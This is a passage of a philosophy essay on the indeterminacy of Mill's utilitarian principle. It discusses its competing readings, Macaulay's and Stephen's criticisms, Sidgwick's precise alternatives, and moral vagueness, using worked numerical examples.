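Suppose a man kicks away a lame beggar's crutch because he enjoys seeing her fall. He gets 1 unit of pleasure and she loses 50. A scolding would stop him from doing it again.

Walking past would have been better by 49 units, so the kick is wrong on the act reading. Any useful code of rules forbids such cruelty, and blaming him does some good, so it is also wrong on the rule and sanction readings. His amusement is clearly not a higher pleasure. On the view that acts are only better or worse than one another, we can't call the kick wrong, only far worse than leaving her alone.

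Mill's principle therefore gives a definite verdict wherever all its reasonable readings agree. Some logicians treat ordinary vague words the same way, an approach called supervaluationism. A man with no hair is definitely bald, because he is bald wherever we draw the line.

Agreement between interpretations of the principle can also settle part of a question. Leaving Anna's money in a drawer isn't the best option under any interpretation, so the principle rules that out even though it doesn't settle which of her two plans is better. And if each reader would get 55 units instead of 30, the reading room would be worth 1,100, and no interpretation would favour the funfair.

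The weak point of this rule is the word "reasonable". If we admit every proposed reading, no verdict will follow from all of them, but agreement reached by throwing out the inconvenient ones is worthless. We can fairly count a reading as reasonable if it is consistent, fits most of what Mill wrote, and would attract someone who did not yet know which verdicts follow from it. People will still disagree about a few readings.

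### When they do not

In Anna's actual case the readings disagree, and she still has to spend the money. She might choose the option that most rows favor, but the count depends on how finely we divide the readings. If we split the act reading into ten versions, each with a different estimate of lost trust, most rows could favor the funfair.

She might instead ask which mistake would be worse. On the simplest act-utilitarian interpretation, choosing the reading room produces 400 fewer units of happiness. On the rule-utilitarian interpretation, choosing the funfair wrongs her friend. The principle gives her no way to convert a wrong into units, so she can't compare the two mistakes. She has to choose an interpretation first, for some reason other than the principle itself.

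This is a bigger problem for Mill than for Ross, because Mill had promised a single standard that would settle conflicts between duties.

### Macaulay's blank forms

Macaulay, attacking Bentham's version of the principle in June 1829, saw a different danger. He expected "the greatest happiness" to become a slogan like "the principles of the constitution", which politicians had used to defend both the Habeas Corpus Act and its suspension. One man would use it to argue for cheap bread, another for dear bread, and landowners would use it to defend the game laws. He compared such principles to the printed forms that law-stationers sell with blanks for the names and circumstances. Everything depends on "the filling up", so the same form can serve an honest claim or a dishonest one.

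His bread example is a good test because many of the blanks are about facts. Suppose a duty on foreign grain gives 1,000 farming families 3 units of happiness each and takes 1 unit from each of 10,000 town families. The duty adds 3,000 units and removes 10,000. A landowner who says it promotes the greatest happiness is mistaken, and someone with better figures can show him why.

But Mill also doesn't specify how much more a higher kind of happiness counts. The landowner can therefore say that country life offers a higher kind, and that we should multiply it by three and a half. That raises the farming families' gain to 10,500 units and justifies the duty. Mill's competent judges could object, but the landowner can probably find judges raised on large estates who agree with him.

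So Macaulay was right about some of the blanks. The best protection is to make people fill them in before they see the result, and to hold them to the same answers next time. If the landowner counts country people's happiness three and a half times over when he defends the grain duty, he must count it the same way when his farm labourers ask for higher wages.

Macaulay thought a tyrant could convince himself that he was pursuing the greatest happiness at least as easily as he could convince himself that he was following the Golden Rule. Macaulay still preferred the Golden Rule because it came with a religious motive for obeying it.

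### Changing the reading under attack

A critic objects that Mill's principle would let a surgeon kill one healthy patient to save five. The defender replies that the best rules forbid this. The critic then asks why anyone should follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good, and the defender answers that Mill judged acts by their results and allowed exceptions.

Both replies have support in Mill's work, but they belong to different readings of it. If results determine what is right, the surgeon objection returns. A defender may change his mind mid-argument, but then he has to withdraw his first answer. Otherwise he is like a forecaster who predicts both rain and sunshine and later cites whichever forecast was right.

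Switching to another reading of Mill's principle doesn't always avoid an objection. Rawls objects that the principle would make slavery just if slavery really produced more happiness than any alternative. This applies to nearly every reading, because those readings all ultimately justify institutions by happiness.

### Stephen against Mill

People can also accept the principle sincerely and draw opposite conclusions from it. James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer, had come to utilitarianism through Bentham, according to Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993). But in 1873 he published *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* as an attack on Mill.

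In *On Liberty*, Mill defends "one very simple principle": society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, and never just for his own good. Stephen did not believe that a utilitarian could accept anything so simple. In a passage quoted in The Spectator's *Mr. Stephen on Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, he says that asking whether liberty is good or bad is as irrational as asking the same about fire. He lists three cases in which compulsion is bad:

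- Its aim is bad, as when someone forces a man to commit murder.
- Its aim is good but it will not work. A punishment for religious opinions may irritate believers without deterring them.
- It works but costs too much, as when a landowner sets spring-guns to shoot trespassers.

Otherwise, he writes, "I do not understand how, upon utilitarian principles, the compulsion can be bad."

Suppose a ban on spirits would make 100 heavy drinkers happier by 50 units each. It would cost 1,000 moderate drinkers 2 units each, and enforcing it would cost another 500:

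(100 × 50) − (1,000 × 2) − 500 = 2,500

The ban passes Stephen's tests. Mill would still oppose it, as long as the drinkers harmed only themselves.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. Mill thought that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it usually "interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place", so he would not have believed the figure of 50. Stephen thought that most people are neither good nor bad until circumstances push them, and that nearly everyone sometimes needs "the spur of hope and the bridle of fear", as The Spectator quotes him. He had admired *On Liberty* when it was published, but his years in India helped change his mind. He still had a factual reason to side with Mill on privacy. He wanted law and public opinion to respect it because he thought regulating families and friendships was like pulling an eyelash from a man's eye with tongs.

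They also disagreed about what happiness is. Mill called one chapter of *On Liberty* "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being", whereas Stephen valued liberty only as a means. If choosing for oneself is part of happiness, and the ban takes 3 units of happiness from each of the 1,100 drinkers, the loss is 3,300 units and the ban does more harm than good. If these units stand for the pleasure of choosing, we can study whether drinkers feel it. But if choosing is good for people whether or not they enjoy it, no study of drinkers will show that the 3 units belong in the sum.

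Stephen went further. He thought happiness a less distinct idea than bodily health, so he proposed to replace "the greatest amount of happiness altogether" with the spread of "the ideal of life formed by the person who sets up the standard". He told a story about a friend who lectured an Afghan chief on his vicious habits. The chief replied that the friend should give the Afghan way of life a fair trial before judging it, which is very close to what Mill requires of a competent judge. Stephen was not persuaded. He thought society should tell grossly sensual and cruel people plainly that it punishes them for reasons of its own, rather than pretend to act out of love or for their happiness. He said that he hated such people, and that if he wanted to make them happy he would pamper their vices.

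The Spectator's reviewer objected that "this is not utilitarianism in any sense whatever", unless God had revealed that the approved way of life would bring more happiness in the end. That seems right, so Stephen's amended standard is not a reasonable reading of Mill's principle. Stephen openly filled the gap in the principle with his own ideal, as Macaulay had expected others to do quietly.

In *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), Sidgwick was mostly unimpressed by the book but thought Stephen had found the right arguments against *On Liberty*. He said Mill had forgotten the limits of the utilitarian method by looking for absolute practical rules. Mill could answer that an absolute rule does best if legislators would abuse every exception, just as most people in Anna's position would misuse an exception that let them break promises when it was useful. Whether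 legislators are that unreliable is again a question of fact.

Most of the disagreement over compulsion therefore seems factual. If Stephen had become convinced that compulsion seldom improves anyone, he would have reached many of Mill's conclusions by applying his own three tests. The nature of happiness matters most when compulsion works, because we only have to decide in that case whether an otherwise better life is still better if someone else has chosen it.

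### Why Mill might leave it open

Suppose a town council has to decide whether to build sewers. One member thinks happiness is pleasure, another thinks it is getting what one wants, and a third thinks it is using one's higher capacities. All three can vote for the sewers, because cholera is painful, nobody wants it, and it kills people who could have used their higher capacities. If the council had to define happiness first, it might not agree in time to prevent the next epidemic.

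People can also agree on the ultimate standard but reason differently day to day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) describes someone who believes that God wills the greatest happiness and has arranged the world so that sensible self-interest will produce it. She accepts the utilitarian principle but decides as an egoist would. On many questions, she and Mill would give the same advice.

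This is a good reason not to insist on definitions where the readings agree, but it doesn't help the same council choose between a reading room and a funfair.

Mill's life provides another argument for leaving the definition of happiness open. In the autumn of 1826 he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, and had to answer no. His idea of happiness changed after this crisis, but he kept the principle. If he had committed himself at fifteen to an exact list of what happiness consists of, he would have had to give up the principle or pretend the list was right.

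This argument has limits too, because learning from experience doesn't always require a vague word. Someone who defines happiness exactly can still discover new things that make people happy. Mill might learn from experience that happiness was different from what he had supposed, but he could not learn from it whether an act must be the best available to be right, so he gained little by leaving that question open.

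### Sidgwick's answers and their price

Sidgwick wanted to find out what follows from given ethical premises, "and with what degree of certainty and precision". He settled many questions that Mill had left open, and at least three of his choices invite serious objections.

Sidgwick compared pleasures only by amount. This avoids having to find a weight for poetry, but it means enough slight pleasures can outweigh any great one. At 2 units each, the pleasures of 301 visitors to the funfair would outweigh everything the 20 readers got from the reading room. In Crisp's example of Haydn and the oyster, Sidgwick would have to say that the oyster has the better life if it lives long enough, which many people find hard to believe.

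Sidgwick also chose the largest total of happiness, counting people who do not yet exist. This leads to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, and it can also have odd effects on a much smaller scale. Suppose couples would meet in the reading room and have ten children who would not otherwise exist, each with 50 units of happiness in a lifetime. That adds 500 units, which brings the reading room to 1,100 against the funfair's 1,000. To choose between them, Anna would in effect have to estimate how many marriages each would lead to.

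Sidgwick's third choice concerned secrecy, which he knew from experience. Fellows of Cambridge colleges had to subscribe to the articles of the Church of England. Sidgwick had doubts, and in 1867 he sent Mill a draft pamphlet on the ethics of subscribing. Mill urged him to take up the larger question of what exceptions there should be to the general duty of truth, which Mill said nobody had treated in a way "at once rational and comprehensive". Sidgwick gave up his fellowship in 1869.

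In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick concluded that an act may be right if the agent can keep it secret, even though it would be wrong to do it openly or recommend it to everyone. He accepted that people should keep this opinion "comparatively secret" too, because it could do harm if it spread.

This gives Anna a clear answer. If her secret breach would do less than 400 units of harm, she should build the funfair and tell nobody that such breaches can be right. The British philosopher Bernard Williams called this view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. An enlightened few would act on a morality that they hid from everyone else, who would have no chance to object. Mill, by contrast, wanted people to recognise exceptions openly and define their limits. Sidgwick's answer follows more strictly from judging each act by its results, but Mill's is easier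 to accept.

Precision also loses supporters. If 70 per cent of Mill's followers accepted each of these three choices, and their opinions on the three were independent, only about 34 per cent would accept all three.

Exact definitions do not supply exact measurements either. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates puts the difference in pleasure between the just and the unjust man at 729. Constantinescu, who cites the figure in *Moral Vagueness*, finds it comic and prefers Aristotle's advice to indicate the truth roughly. Sidgwick could tell Anna exactly what to add up, but she would still have to guess how much each visitor enjoyed the merry-go-round.

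### Does "right" have borderline cases?

Most of the disagreements in the table come from words with several senses and from questions Mill did not answer. Even if everyone settled on one reading, "right" might still have borderline cases, as "bald" does. Wen observes that many people would permit killing one person to save a billion but not to save five, and that for some numbers in between the answer seems vague. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, imagines a fertilised egg growing into a child in an artificial incubator. At some stage we give it a higher moral status than a cat, but it is hard to believe this happens at a particular millisecond.

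Philosophers explain borderline cases in three main ways. The vagueness may lie in our words, because nobody decided how few hairs make a man bald. It may lie in our knowledge, because there is an exact number but we can't discover it. Or it may lie in the world, so that even someone who knew everything and used exact words would find no sharp line.

In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Schoenfield (2016) argues that moral realists, who believe in moral facts that do not depend on what people think or say, must accept the third explanation. If English speakers had used "bald" a little differently, the word would have had a slightly different meaning and nobody would have been mistaken. A realist can't easily say the same about "wrong", because she thinks that people who drew the line elsewhere would be making a moral mistake, not just using the word differently.

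Realists can reply that the vagueness still comes from language, because even complete data about how people use "wrong" may not settle its exact meaning. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends the second explanation, that there are exact lines we cannot know. He rejects several recent arguments that this view fails for morality.

The debate matters less for Mill than for someone who believes in a threshold for killing. An act utilitarian already has an exact threshold when the lives at stake are equally happy, so his borderline cases come from measuring happiness. Suppose the competent judges could reasonably give poetry any weight between 1.5 and 1.8. The reading room is then worth between 900 and 1,080 units, which may or may not be more than the funfair's 1,000. Anna can't find the correct weight, either because it is undiscoverable or because there isn't one.

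If rightness comes in degrees, we seem not to need an exact point at which killing one person to save others becomes permissible. The killing would simply become less bad as the number saved increases. In the same way, we can give someone's height in centimetres instead of arguing about whether he is tall.

That works for height because we can measure it in centimetres. If it is vague how much weight poetry should get, it will also be vague whether the reading room is better than the funfair, even if we never call either of them right or wrong. Mill also connected wrongness with punishment, and some decisions about punishment do not come in degrees. A judge can make a sentence longer or shorter, but the court must first decide whether to convict.
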